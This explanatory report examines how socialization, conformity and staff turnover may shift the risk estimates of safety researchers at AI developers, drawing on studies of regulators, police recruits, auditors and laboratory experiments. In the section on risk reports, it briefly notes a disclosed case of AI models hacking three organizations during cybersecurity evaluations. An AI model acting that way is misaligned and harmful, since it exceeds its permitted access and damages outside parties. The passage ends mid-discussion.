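# Cognitive capture and belief drift among safety researchers who join AI developers

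## What belief drift is and what it is not

Belief drift is a change in someone's estimate of a risk that comes from their social setting and not from evidence about the risk. This report concerns safety researchers, who work to find, measure or reduce the dangers of AI systems, and in particular those who join AI developers such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which train frontier AI models. Money is an obvious worry about such jobs, but colleagues, loyalties and ordinary office talk may also change what a researcher sincerely believes without her noticing. Direct evidence is thin. Most of what is known about belief drift comes from other occupations, chiefly bank supervision and auditing, and only partly applies to AI researchers.

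A hypothetical researcher joins a developer believing there is a 30% chance of AI causing a catastrophe. Two years later, someone asks her the same question in the same words, and she answers 10%. At least five things could explain the difference.

She may have learned something from unpublished test results she has seen inside the company. Perhaps a failure she used to fear has turned out to be much harder to produce than she thought. A change is warranted if her evidence would justify it. If the whole drop is warranted, outsiders should want to hear her reasons and may want to move their own estimates towards 10%.

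In belief drift, the people around her change her estimate instead. Colleagues she likes and respects treat catastrophe as remote, the team has no comfortable word for it, and 30% has started to sound like an outsider's estimate.

Financial interest could produce the same answer. If she holds shares in the company, she has a reason to hope its products are safe, and that hope can shape what she believes without her being dishonest.

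She may also still privately believe 30% but give a different answer in public, perhaps because she signed a confidentiality agreement or doesn't want to embarrass her team. The risk estimate that matters for drift is the probability a person privately assigns to a stated harm, so a change in only her public answer is not a change in belief.

The remaining explanation is selection and attrition, meaning differences in who is hired and who leaves. It cannot explain a change in one named woman's answer, but it can easily explain a change in a survey average. Suppose that five of a team's ten researchers say 50% and five say 10%, which averages to 30%. If the five who said 50% resign, the average falls to 10% even though nobody has changed their mind. Exame's *Do fim do mundo ao próximo Claude* (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, left Anthropic in September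 2026 with a warning that the technology could threaten humanity's survival. One such resignation hardly moves an average, but a steady trickle of them could.

### Where the definition gets awkward

A drifted belief can still be true. If the true chance of catastrophe is 5%, a researcher whose colleagues have talked her down from 30% to 10% is now closer to the truth. The problem is that the same colleagues would have brought her to 10% even if the true chance were much higher. Drift can also raise an estimate. Someone who works among people who expect disaster may come to think it more likely, and the researcher's original 30% may itself have been shaped largely by the people she spent time with before.

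Drift is hard to distinguish from learning when a researcher moves toward her colleagues' opinions, because an opinion can be evidence. If an engineer she works with has run experiments that she has not, his confidence should count for something with her. Drift is then the part of her change in belief that goes beyond what his knowledge justifies, which is hard to measure even in principle.

Several related terms describe parts of the social setting. Organizational socialization is the process by which a newcomer learns and takes on an organization's habits, values and assumptions. Social identification is how much a person sees membership in a group as part of who they are. It is called professional identification when the group is the person's profession rather than their employer or industry. Professional identification may make a researcher less likely to take on her employer's views,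 because if she thinks of herself first as a member of a research field, she has a standard to hold her employer to.

The discussion below sets money aside, although in real cases it is mixed with other influences. Anthropic's stock market debut on 19 November 2026 brought in $81 billion, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, and nobody could show that an employee with shares had changed her mind for purely social reasons. Financial and social influence are still worth separating because they call for different remedies. A company could take away every researcher's shares without changing their friendships or vocabulary. The legal scholar James Kwak (2014) made the equivalent point about government agencies in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, arguing that rules that guard only against material self-interest protect officials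 from bribery but leave the other channels of influence open.

### From Stigler to "cognitive capture"

The idea that overseers come to share the industry's view is much older than AI. Kay (2018), in *the mechanisms of regulatory capture*, quotes someone who, in the early days of American railroad regulation, advised the railroads not to destroy the commission that supervised them. He predicted that the older the commission got, the more it would "take the business and railroad view of things". He did not explain in that passage how this would happen.

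The theory that came to dominate the subject does not require anyone's views to change. In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* that an industry, as a rule, acquires its own regulation and has it run for its benefit. He reasoned that only the state has the power to coerce, and that industries want to use that power, above all to keep out new competitors. Politicians need votes and money, which the industry organizes to supply because it has a large stake in each decision. Each consumer loses too little for it to be worth finding out. Everyone in this account acts out of self-interest, including the consumers who stay uninformed.

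Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, point out that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article, and that political scientists and historians had described industry-dominated agencies before him. Two of the criticisms they collect bear on belief drift. One is that the theory allows officials only a narrow range of self-interested motives. The other concerns his evidence. Stigler compared the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s and found that they were looser where the average railroad haul was longer. Trucks competed with railroads mainly over short distances, so he inferred that railroads had pushed for strict limits where trucks threatened their business. But states with long hauls may also be thinly populated, so that heavy trucks endanger fewer people, and a legislature that cared only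 about the public might have set the same limits. Similarly, the fact that the researcher's 10% figure suits her employer does not show how she arrived at it.

Willem Buiter, an economist at the London School of Economics and a former Bank of England official, put belief at the center. In *Central Banks and Financial Crises*, a paper for the 2008 conference of central bankers at Jackson Hole, he accused the US Federal Reserve of "cognitive regulatory capture". Nobody had bought or blackmailed the Fed, on his account. Its officials had ended up "internalising, as if by osmosis, the objectives, interests and perception of reality" of Wall Street. He explicitly preferred an explanation from social psychology and small-group behavior to the economists' story about organized interests. (The Jackson Hole paper was probably not the phrase's first outing: Naked Capitalism's *‘Summer’ Rerun* (2008),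 a blog post from the same week, has him making the charge "for some time".)

Buiter's main evidence was the Fed's emergency interest-rate cut of three quarters of a percentage point in January 2008. He thought the only news that could explain it was falling share prices and fear in the financial sector. He conceded that this inference is uncertain, since share prices can carry real information about where the economy is heading. He also inferred the Fed's beliefs from its decisions. He wrote that the Fed believes what Wall Street tells it, but in the same sentence weakened this to the claim that it acts as if it does. He concluded that capture is "consistent with the observed facts", which would also be true of several rival explanations.

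In a 2009 interview with Prospect, Adair Turner, who chaired Britain's Financial Services Authority, distinguished "overt lobbying power" from "regulatory capture through the intellectual zeitgeist". He said that a very successful industry tends to create a general assumption that whatever it says must be sensible, and that the many good economists at investment banks were unlikely to write papers arguing that finance had grown too large. Guarded speech or financial interest would explain the economists' silence at least as well as drift would, and Turner did not try to separate these explanations. A year later, he used the phrase "cognitive capture" in an interview with the US commission investigating the crisis. Kwak reports that he meant supervisors' tendency to solve problems together with a bank when they should be enforcing the rules on it.

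Cognitive capture is the process by which an overseer comes to see the world as the industry it oversees does, without bribery or conscious favor. Kwak's term is cultural capture, meaning capture that works through identity, status and relationships. He writes that in most cases it will be impossible to prove that cultural capture decided an outcome, because there are always several explanations for why a person holds a belief. In a 2013 blog post, *Tobin Project Book on Regulatory Capture*, he said the hard part of the chapter had been telling cultural capture apart from "plain old ideology".

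### An employee is not a regulator

All of these writers were describing public officials. A bank supervisor owes the bank no loyalty, and if she starts to think like a banker, something has gone wrong by the standards of her job. A safety researcher employed by a developer reports to its managers, and some loyalty to it is a normal part of the work. The word "capture" suggests that the industry has won over someone independent, and she was never independent in that sense.

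A safety researcher at an AI developer is more exposed to the company than a bank supervisor is to a bank, since she has no outside office to return to and no public mandate, so one might expect any social effect on her views to be larger. She also sees far more of the relevant evidence than most supervisors do, so more of any change in her views may be warranted. And because the company hired her to find dangers, she has done her job well when she uncovers alarming behavior in a model, and may gain standing among her colleagues. Banks seldom receive an unfriendly examiner that way. Findings from bank supervision can therefore show that closeness may bend judgment even when the overseer is not on the firm's payroll, but they cannot show how large the effect is inside an AI company, and may not even show its direction.

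### Why a private estimate matters to anyone else

What safety researchers believe affects what developers tell the public about risk. Developers publish system cards, which describe a model's tests and hazards when it is released, and some publish longer risk reports. Staff write these documents, and the decisive points in them are judgments rather than measurements. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) claims that severe and pervasive undetected misalignment is "very unlikely" in its models. Misalignment means that a system pursues aims its makers did not intend. One of the supporting arguments is the company's experience with its own earlier models, evidence that insiders mostly have to weigh for everyone else.

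Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, changed the overall rating in that assessment, putting the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment at "low rather than very low". Anthropic attributed the change to greater uncertainty after recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. A month earlier, it had disclosed that its models had hacked three organizations during such evaluations. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks after the first card, kept the rating at "low".

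This change appears warranted, and it was towards more concern, whereas one would expect a company's culture to encourage less. But it is a poor test of drift, because the incidents were public and hard to ignore. A better test would compare the company's rating with one from equally informed outsiders, who are scarce. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the misalignment section of the August report for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* states that they worked solely from Anthropic's own report and that the company could have vetoed publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. They also expect future reviews to run on different terms. Reviewers who have only the insiders' account can check its reasoning much better than they can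 check what it leaves out. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agreed with the "low" rating for the model Anthropic released in November, but remarked that borderline ratings of this type remain "a function of vibes".

Larger decisions depend on the same judgments. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in the essay that KTVU covered that he believes it is possible to build AI safely, and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". That commitment is only as reliable as the beliefs behind it. Researchers' judgments would also matter if a developer announced that it had solved alignment, the problem of making AI systems behave as people intend. No agreed test would show whether the claim was true, so the public would have to rely heavily on what the researchers who had worked on it said.

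### Odds, log-odds and likelihood ratios

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability, gives the size of the change that evidence warrants. Under this rule, the new odds of a claim are the old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio of the evidence. The odds are the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false, p/(1−p), so a 30% estimate is odds of 3 to 7, or about 0.43. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

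Suppose, with invented numbers again, that the researcher runs a demanding test for deceptive behavior and the model passes. She thinks a pass had a 40% chance if catastrophe is coming and an 80% chance if it is not. The likelihood ratio is 0.4/0.8, or one half, so the pass halves her odds of catastrophe. A pass on a second, independent test with the same ratio halves them again.

| | Probability | Odds | Log-odds |
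|---|---|---|---|
| On joining | 30% | 0.43 | −0.85 |
| After one passed test | 17.6% | 0.21 | −1.54 |
| After two passed tests | 9.7% | 0.11 | −2.23 |

The last column gives the log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1−p). Multiplying odds is the same as adding log-odds, so on this scale independent pieces of evidence add up, and each passed test subtracts the same 0.69. In percentage points, the first test appears to have moved her by twelve and the second by eight, though they were equally strong. The distortion is worse at low probabilities, where going from 1% to about 0.26% takes as much evidence as going from 30% to 10%.

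Now suppose the second test nearly repeated the first and told her almost nothing new. Her evidence then justifies an estimate of 17.6%, but she says 10%, or −2.20 in log-odds. The first test accounts for 0.69 of her total change of 1.35, and no evidence supports the other 0.66. If her colleagues' influence caused that part of the change, it is belief drift. In a real case, the weak point is the likelihood ratio for the first test, because it depends on the researcher's own judgment of how strong a pass is as evidence. The people who may have influenced her estimate may have influenced that judgment too.

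## How newcomers take on an organization's outlook, and how hiring and departures imitate it

A researcher who joins an AI developer probably spends her first week learning who decides what and how much testing her new team considers enough before a release, rather than revising her probability of catastrophe. Organizational socialization mostly starts with practical questions like these. If it changes her beliefs about risk, the change is a by-product of learning the job, which is one reason she may not notice it.

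### From asking a question to no longer asking it

Research on newcomers usually begins with what they don't know. In *New Horizons for Newcomer Organizational Socialization*, Bauer, Erdogan and colleagues (2025) write that newcomers are usually uncertain about their tasks, what other people expect, their colleagues and the organization. According to the theory that long dominated the field, newcomers find this uncertainty unpleasant and look for information to get rid of it.

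Newcomers absorb much of an organization's outlook from the people already there. Researchers call supervisors, mentors and coworkers "socialization agents" because they explain the role and help a newcomer interpret what goes on around her. Their answers often contain more than she asked for. Suppose a new researcher asks how long her team tests a model before release, and a colleague tells her five days, or ten for a big one. (The figures are invented.) Along with the schedule, she has probably accepted that five days is a sensible length, although nobody has argued for that. If she had asked whether five days is enough, her colleague would have had to give reasons, and she could have judged them.

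A newcomer also learns what the organization rewards. Pay and promotion matter, but so do smaller things, such as whose memos senior people read and who gets a reputation for being difficult. She can adapt to all of this without changing her beliefs. *International Institutions and Socialization in Europe*, the introduction to a 2005 journal issue on officials in European bodies, distinguishes three mechanisms that people often group together as "fitting in." In strategic calculation, a person follows the local norm because she benefits from doing so. In role playing, she does what people in her position do, without working out whether it benefits her. In normative suasion, others convince her that the norm is right.

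Three researchers might write "low risk" in the same kind of document, one because her manager prefers it, another because such documents always use that phrase, and the third because her colleagues have persuaded her. Only the third has changed her mind, and the change may be warranted if her colleagues' arguments were good. Belief drift fits most naturally between the second case, role playing, and the third, persuasion. A researcher first uses a phrase because everyone else does, then gradually comes to believe it without being persuaded by any argument.

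It is hard to say when she stops noticing the assumption. One plausible sign is that a newer hire asks her, now an insider, how long the tests take, and she says five days without a second thought. The process may not be smooth. In one study that Bauer and colleagues describe, newcomers' willingness to rely on their group and to talk honestly about their feelings grew in bursts, with plateaus in between.

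### Six pairs of tactics

Organizations differ in how deliberately they shape newcomers' outlook. *Toward a theory of organizational socialization* (Van Maanen and Schein, 1977 working paper; final version 1979) sorts these differences into six pairs of opposites. The last column of the table is a judgment about what would suit a fast-growing AI company, not a finding about any real one.

| Pair | First approach | Opposite approach | Likely to suit a fast-growing AI company |
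|---|---|---|---|
| Collective or individual | Newcomers go through it as a group | Each newcomer goes through it alone | Collective for the first few days, then individual |
| Formal or informal | Training takes place away from the real work | Newcomers learn on the job | Informal |
| Sequential or random | The steps come in a set order | There is no set order | Random |
| Fixed or variable | Newcomers know the timetable in advance | It takes as long as it takes | Variable |
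| Serial or disjunctive | Experienced insiders act as role models | There is no role model to follow | Serial, if there are enough experienced insiders |
| Investiture or divestiture | The organization affirms who the newcomer already is | The organization tries to strip that away | Investiture |

A company that needs a new researcher's help with a model due out next month has little reason to put her through a long training course that would soon be out of date. It also has no obvious reason to break down her existing identity, since it hired her for her expertise. Whether it uses the serial tactic is harder to predict. In a company that has doubled its staff in a year, half the employees are newcomers, and a "veteran" may have been there for eighteen months. A few early employees might then shape everyone's assumptions, or the newcomers might largely shape one another's.

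Later researchers usually call the first approach in each pair "institutionalized" and the second "individualized". Ashforth and Saks, in *Socialization tactics*, surveyed business school graduates four months and ten months into new jobs. Those who went through a more institutionalized process reported more job satisfaction and commitment, and identified more with the organization. They were also less likely to try to change how their job was done, or to succeed if they tried.

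On this evidence, an AI company's loose style should leave a researcher with more of her own outlook than a tightly run training program would. This is limited reassurance, because Ashforth and Saks grouped the six tactics together, while the company in the table mixes the two styles. Its schedules and training are individualized, but the tactics that involve other people, role models and affirmation, are institutionalized, and these might well matter most for belief. A researcher will probably defend her views if her employer attacks them, but she has no reason to be wary if it tells her that her worries are exactly why it hired her. The graduates also rated themselves, and they were asked only about their jobs, not whether their other opinions had changed.

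### Adjusting to a job is not changing one's mind

The largest body of evidence on newcomers has the same gap. *Newcomer adjustment during organizational socialization* (Bauer, Bodner and colleagues, 2007) is a meta-analysis, or statistical summary, of 70 studies. It related two influences, the organization's tactics and how actively newcomers sought information, to three signs of adjustment: whether colleagues accepted the newcomers, whether they understood their roles, and whether they could do the work. It then related these signs to job satisfaction, commitment, performance and whether newcomers stayed or left. Structured tactics generally went with better adjustment.

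None of these outcomes is a belief about the world outside the job. A safety researcher could be popular, clear about her role and good at it while privately holding to her original 30%, and another could change her views a great deal without ever settling in. The meta-analysis is good evidence that organizations can affect how well people adjust, but it doesn't show whether adjusting also changes their opinions.

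The 2025 update by Bauer and colleagues is much bigger, with 256 eligible studies, 183 of which they could use in the analysis. They added perceived fit, a newcomer's sense that she and the organization suit each other, as another sign of adjustment. This is closer to outlook, but a high score could mean either that the company changed her or that she chose a company she already agreed with. They also emphasize social acceptance, which seems more relevant to drift than task mastery, because a person whose colleagues have accepted her has something to lose by disagreeing with them.

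### Bennington students, police recruits and new auditors

Better evidence would come from measuring people's opinions when they arrive and again after they have been there for a while. In the classic example, the social psychologist Theodore Newcomb measured the social and political attitudes of the entering class and the other students at Bennington College, a newly founded women's college in Vermont, in 1935. Most of the students came from wealthy, conservative families and had joined a community of liberal teachers and older students. Newcomb surveyed each class again just before it graduated. On average, the students left with distinctly more liberal views than they had when they arrived. The women their classmates most admired also tended to be among the more liberal, so a new student could easily see which opinions went with high standing.

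Researchers went back to these women in the 1960s and again in the 1980s. For the 1980s round, the team planned to interview about 400 surviving graduates by telephone and link their answers to the earlier data, according to the grant application on Grantome, a database of research funding. Most of the women had kept the liberal outlook they acquired at college. Newcomb thought this was partly because they later chose husbands and friends who shared it.

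The Bennington research shows that a community can change its members' views on major public questions, and that the change can last for decades. It does not show how much of the change was drift. The students lived through the Depression and the New Deal, which gave them plenty of evidence, and many political attitudes depend on values, so they can't be checked against a correct answer. The students were also very young and lived on a small campus. An AI researcher of 35 with a home and friends elsewhere is presumably harder to influence. But if her opinion does change, leaving the company might not restore it, especially if most of her friends still work in the industry.

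In *Police Socialization* (1972), an early version of a 1975 article, the organizational theorist John Van Maanen reports on 136 recruits in a big-city American police department that he calls "Union City". The recruits came from four training classes at different stages, and each class received a questionnaire once a month for five months. Van Maanen also joined one academy class and then spent about three months in the back seats of patrol cars, watching recruits work with the experienced officers who were training them.

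The recruits arrived keen, but their motivation fell quickly. Their commitment to the department also fell, though it stayed above that of bank employees, hospital employees and several other groups who answered the same questions. One veteran advised newcomers to "forget everything you've learned in the academy". By the sixth month, the recruits' attitudes to the job were close to those of officers with two years' service.

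Half of Van Maanen's measure of motivation was a belief, which makes it relevant to the study of drift. He asked recruits how much they valued rewards such as their supervisor's approval, and how likely they thought hard work was to bring them. The value they put on the rewards hardly changed, so motivation fell mainly because they increasingly doubted that hard work led to any of them. Sergeants rated the recruits' performance once, near the end of the study. Recruits who were highly motivated on the first day tended to get good ratings (a correlation of 0.36), but those who were highly motivated in the seventh month tended to get bad ones (−0.41). Van Maanen suggests that the less hopeful attitudes were possibly more realistic. The recruits' sharp, shared change toward the veterans' view may therefore have been at least partly accurate learning about the department, and not just an effect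 of cultural pressure.

Those two correlations are uncertain because each rests on fewer than 40 recruits. They also come from different recruits, since no class answered questionnaires in both months. The response rate fell from 90% to 57% over the five rounds, but Van Maanen found few differences between the recruits who stopped answering and those who continued. Resignations are unlikely to explain the change, because almost everyone who stopped answering stayed in the department. The study is therefore fairly good evidence that individual recruits changed, and that they changed quickly. AI researchers would probably not change as fast. The recruits went through twelve weeks of punitive drill at a police academy, where being a minute late could mean an extra day's work, whereas a developer welcomes a sought-after scientist. The six weeks each recruit then spent beside an experienced officer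 are more comparable to the way a researcher learns from her team.

The new auditors in Jennifer Chatman's *Matching People and Organizations* (1991) resemble AI researchers more closely in education and career stage. Chatman tracked 171 people starting their careers at eight of the largest US accounting firms. She compared each recruit's values with the firm's on arrival and again later, so she could study selection and socialization in the same people. Recruits whose values matched the firm's on arrival adjusted faster, and those who went through more intensive socialization ended up closer to the firm's values. The recruits who matched best were the most satisfied and tended to stay longer.

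So hiring, influence and departures were all making auditors' values more like their firms' at the same time, and no one of the three could alone explain why a firm's auditors were so alike a few years later. But Chatman did not randomly assign recruits to more or less socialization, and firms may have given more attention to people whose values were already moving toward the firm's. Her measure covered values at work, such as how much weight someone gives to taking risks or working in a team. People's values can move toward their employer's while their estimate of a particular danger stays the same, and I would not expect the size of one change to predict the size of the other.

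### The European Commission, where the effect was weak

By contrast, the European Commission seems to have barely changed its members' outlook, though it had every opportunity to do so. The Commission proposes European Union law and chooses its own permanent staff, whose duty is to serve the European interest over that of any one country. Hooghe (2005), in *Several Roads Lead to International Norms, but Few Via International Socialization*, reasoned that if any international organization could win over its employees, this one could. She used questionnaires from top officials, 105 from around 1996 and 93 from 2002, and scored each official from 1 to 7 on support for giving European institutions more power relative to national governments.

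After allowing for other influences, she found that each extra year of service was associated with 0.014 more points of support. At that rate, an official who arrived neutral would need 71 years to become a mild supporter. The estimate is no larger than its margin of error, so the true effect could easily be zero. The best predictor of officials' views was whether they came from a federal country, such as Germany or Belgium, where people are used to dividing power between levels of government.

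Among the 78 officials who had joined before they turned 30, however, each year was associated with a shift of 0.077 points, so the same change would take about thirteen years. Hooghe found no sign that people changed faster in their first years in the job. The newcomers she interviewed mostly described trying to understand the place, and she comments that understanding rules is one thing and "being persuaded by them is another". The police recruits' attitudes, by contrast, had nearly caught up with the veterans' in six months. This may partly be because an attitude to one's own job is easier to change than a political conviction.

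A researcher's view of catastrophic risk could be like either. If she has argued about it for ten years and built her career on it, it is probably more like a conviction. Hooghe expected socialization to work best on broad questions with no clear effect on anyone's career, and self-interest to dominate where that effect is clear. Her results roughly support this, although most of the "socialization" she measured had taken place before people joined the Commission. The probability of an AI catastrophe is a broad question of this sort, while deciding whether a particular model is safe enough to release next week has much clearer consequences for the person who answers.

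There are also reasons to expect a stronger effect at an AI developer, where many researchers join young. Hooghe argues that organizations shape people more when they control their members' prospects and those members have few competing loyalties, but Commission officials remain closely tied to national governments and parties. National officials who attend working groups of the EU's Council take their cues mainly from home, according to another study she cites. Officials on temporary loan to Brussels have still more reason to do so because they expect to return to a national ministry, whereas a safety researcher usually has no comparable job to return to.

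However, Hooghe's figures compare officials with different lengths of service rather than tracking individuals over time, and the long-serving officials differed from the recent ones in other ways. Some remembered the Second World War and had joined to help prevent another. More than half of the officials she interviewed for the first survey had left the Commission by September 2001. If officials who disliked European integration tended to leave early, those who stayed would look more supportive even if the Commission had never changed anybody's mind. This could partly explain the effect she found among people who joined young.

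### When nobody changes their mind

Benjamin Schneider's 1987 article *The People Make the Place* gives the best-known account of how hiring and departures can produce a shared outlook. In the organizational psychologist's attraction-selection-attrition model, people apply to organizations where they expect to fit in, organizations hire applicants who seem to fit, and those who don't fit tend to leave. The people who remain grow more alike. The organization's culture is largely a result of who joins and stays, though it can look like the cause of their shared outlook.

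Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a developer hires 100 safety researchers. Fifty think the chance of catastrophe is 10% and fifty think it is 40%, so they average 25%. Over the next year, 20% of the first fifty leave, and so do 60% of the more worried fifty. That leaves 40 people at 10% and 20 people at 40%:

(40 × 10% + 20 × 40%) / 60 = 20%

Departures alone have lowered the average by five percentage points. If they continue at the same rates, the original hires look like this:

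| Years since joining | Researchers at 10% | Researchers at 40% | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 25% |
| 1 | 40 | 20 | 20% |
| 2 | 32 | 8 | 16% |
| 3 | about 26 | about 3 | about 13% |

If the company has hired a similar group every year and someone surveys the whole staff on a single day, new arrivals average 25%, people with a year's service 20%, and people with three years' service about 13%. The estimates fall fastest at first and then level off, as they would if newcomers quickly absorbed their colleagues' views. Results from a single day can't show whether this pattern comes from people changing their views or from departures.

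Hiring replacements doesn't fully undo the effect, even if the company recruits equally from both camps. Suppose it keeps the team at 100 by replacing everyone who leaves. The team settles at 75 researchers who say 10% and 25 who say 40%, because 15 people then leave each camp every year (20% of 75 and 60% of 25) and 15 join each. The team's average estimate is 17.5%, although newcomers average 25%. It would be lower still if recruiters preferred people who resembled the existing staff. *Hiring as Cultural Matching* (Rivera, 2012) describes how elite professional service firms favor candidates who are culturally similar to the people hiring them. Recruiters with a similar preference for someone who "gets how we think about risk" could easily mistake it for a judgment about competence.

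The model does not show which way the average would move at a real AI developer. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 80% might refuse to work for one, or might feel obliged to join and try to influence its decisions. Researchers who come to think the danger is slight may lose interest in safety work and move to a product team, which would push the safety team's average up. The effect of departures depends on how their rates differ between the worried and the unworried, which a few well-known resignations like Coxon's cannot show. Turnover in general is high enough to matter. Bauer and colleagues cite an estimate that, even before the pandemic, over a third of new hires left their organization within a year.

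Unlike drift, attrition changes a group's average opinion without changing anyone's mind. In the example, the forty people who left in the first year average 32.5%, and surveying them together with the sixty who stayed would bring the average back to 25%. Following the same people from the day they joined would also show whether individuals had changed their views, provided that the researchers kept following those who left. Comparing them with similar people who never joined would help rule out changes that were happening everywhere.

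Departures and drift probably reinforce each other. A researcher whose estimate is 40% started the first year on a team where half her colleagues agreed with her. After that year's resignations, only a third do, and the people she used to compare notes with have left. She has not changed her estimate so far, but she now hears the case for 10% twice as often as the case for 40%.

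## How colleagues' opinions move a risk estimate

A researcher who puts the chance of catastrophe at 30% and hears her colleagues put it at 5% has two reasons to lower her estimate. One is that they may know something she doesn't, which psychologists call informational influence. The other is that she wants to get on with them and dislikes being the only person at lunch who thinks the work could end in disaster, which is called normative influence.

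A researcher who treats her colleagues' opinions as evidence (informational influence) can easily give them too much weight, so her risk estimate can drift even when she is trying to learn. The wish to fit in (normative influence) may change only what she says to colleagues and not the estimate itself.

### A light in the dark and a line on a screen

A stationary point of light seems to wander in a completely dark room. The psychologist Muzafer Sherif used this illusion to study social influence because people have almost no basis for judging how far the light moves. In *An Experimental Approach to the Study of Attitudes* (1937), he describes a subject who had been estimating the movement at about three inches. After the experimenter remarked that she was underestimating, her estimates rose to about five or six inches.

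The influence can persist when people judge alone. *A Study in Ego Functioning* (Sherif and Harvey, 1952) cites an experiment in which people judged the light alone and then beside a prestigious partner. Those whose judgments changed more in the partner's company kept more closely to the shared standard when they judged alone four weeks later. They no longer had a partner to please, so they had probably come to see the light that way.

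Solomon Asch tested conformity with an easy question. His subjects had to say which of three lines matched a fourth, after hearing several of his accomplices agree on an obviously wrong answer. *The power of social influence* (Franzen and Mader, 2023) reports that subjects answered wrongly in 36.8% of those trials, and that the average across 44 close replications was 25%. In Franzen and Mader's own replication at the University of Bern, with 202 usable participants, the error rate was 33%. It fell to 25% among people who earned a Swiss franc for each correct answer.

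Paying for accuracy reduced conformity here, as expected, but it may increase conformity on difficult questions. Franzen and Mader describe an experiment with 90 people in which money reduced conformity when the task was easy and increased it when the task was hard. In another experiment, with 391 people online, paying for correct answers to trivia questions made participants choose the most popular answer more often. The evidence on payment is mixed and several of the samples are small, but the pattern makes sense because people who badly want the right answer and cannot work it out have good reason to look at what others think. Most safety researchers presumably care a great deal about being right about catastrophe and have no way to look up the answer, so their sincerity may not protect them much from conforming.

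The Bern participants also answered five political questions aloud, after hearing the accomplices' replies. When the accomplices said that Swiss trade unions should have more power, 72% of participants agreed, compared with 29% when the accomplices said the unions should not. The average gap over the five questions was 38 percentage points. Franzen and Mader treat this as close to the result for the line-judging task, but the gap is between groups that heard opposite answers, so each answer probably shifted opinions by less than 38 points.

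None of these answers shows what the participants believed afterwards. Researchers usually test this by comparing people who answer in private with people who answer aloud. *Quantifying compliance and acceptance through public and private social conformity* points out that these are different people, and that comparing each person's public answer with their own private one would be more sensitive. Discussion among people who are not acting may also have more effect than accomplices do. In an experiment by Mallinson and Hatemi (2018), *The effects of information and social conformity on opinion change*, 38% of participants changed their opinion on a local political issue after a face-to-face discussion lasting 30 to 45 minutes, compared with 8% after reading material that contradicted their opinion. The experiment had only 58 participants. Some of them may also have changed their minds for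 good reasons, because a discussion contains arguments as well as pressure.

### Norms that outlive their founders

A company's view of risk may have started with a handful of early employees who have since left. In 1961, Robert Jacobs and Donald Campbell used Sherif's light to test whether a group's view can outlast the people who started it. Participants left to themselves estimated that the light moved about 4 inches. The experimenters placed accomplices in the groups to claim that it moved 15 or 16 inches, then replaced them one at a time with ordinary participants. Once the accomplices were gone, they kept replacing the longest-serving member, so that each newcomer learned from people who had once been newcomers.

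The exaggeration persisted for several rounds after the last accomplice had left, but it shrank quickly. Each newcomer gave a slightly lower estimate than the people she learned from, and these small differences gradually brought the group back towards 4 inches. The false norm never survived intact, though Jacobs and Campbell had expected that it might with enough accomplices at the start. They concluded that social influence alone cannot sustain an arbitrary tradition.

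MacNeil and Sherif (1976), in *Norm change over subject generations as a function of arbitrariness*, thought that 15 or 16 inches was too implausible, and too narrow a range, to test a norm fairly. They repeated the experiment with teenage boys in groups of four, who made 30 judgments each before a new boy replaced one of them. In some groups the accomplices gave a moderately exaggerated range of 9 to 15 inches, and in others an extreme range of 15 to 21. Groups with no accomplices averaged about 4 to 6 inches.

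| | Moderate norm: average judgment | Moderate norm: share within range | Extreme norm: average judgment | Extreme norm: share within range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last group with an accomplice | 11.8 in | 97% | 16.9 in | 79% |
| First group without one | 11.2 in | 91% | 15.9 in | 63% |
| Fourth group without one | 9.9 in | 72% | 8.2 in | 5% |
| Eighth group without one | 7.3 in | 27% | 6.5 in | 2% |

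By the fourth group, none of the boys had ever sat with an accomplice. Those under the moderate norm still reported about twice the natural distance, while the extreme norm had nearly disappeared. Each figure comes from only two groups, so the exact rates of decline are unreliable, but the difference between the two norms is large.

If something similar holds at an AI developer, an outlook that moderately understates a danger would last longer than one that dismisses it altogether, because each newcomer would find less in it to correct. In the laboratory, newcomers corrected the group's estimates using what they saw, but a researcher's own impression of catastrophic risk is much vaguer than her impression of a light, and may come largely from the last group she worked with.

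Some norms go uncorrected. In a 1971 experiment that MacNeil and Sherif describe, Weick and Gilfillan had groups of three play a number game using an arbitrarily chosen procedure. Groups given a complicated procedure had switched to an easier one by the fourth generation, while those given an easy procedure kept it through all eleven generations, even though other procedures would have worked just as well. A habit of testing models for five days is like the easy procedure, because it is convenient and daily work gives nobody a reason to replace it.

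Rapid hiring might weaken the outlook that a developer's staff pass on to newcomers. MacNeil and Sherif recall a US Army custom by which enlisted men spoke to officers in the third person ("Does the lieutenant want his coffee now?"). Veterans had some success imposing it on the first wartime draftees, but so many more newcomers arrived that the custom had almost disappeared within about a year. A developer that doubles its staff every year might lose its founders' assumptions in the same way.

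### What happens to numerical estimates

A risk estimate is a number, so experiments on numerical guesses can show whether people get closer to the truth when they see one another's numbers. Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues tested this in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011), with 144 students in Zürich divided into groups of twelve. The students sat in separate cubicles and answered six factual questions, such as how many murders Switzerland had registered in 2006, five times each in a row. Between rounds, they saw the group's average, everyone's individual estimates, or nothing. They earned up to 1.40 francs for an estimate near the truth, with no reward for agreeing with others.

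The students' guesses converged when they could see one another's answers and hardly did so otherwise, but the group's combined estimate did not become significantly more accurate. Lorenz and colleagues also found that, when students saw others' answers, a range starting from the middle of the group had to include about one more person's guess on each side before it contained the true answer. These students also became more confident than those who had not seen others' answers.

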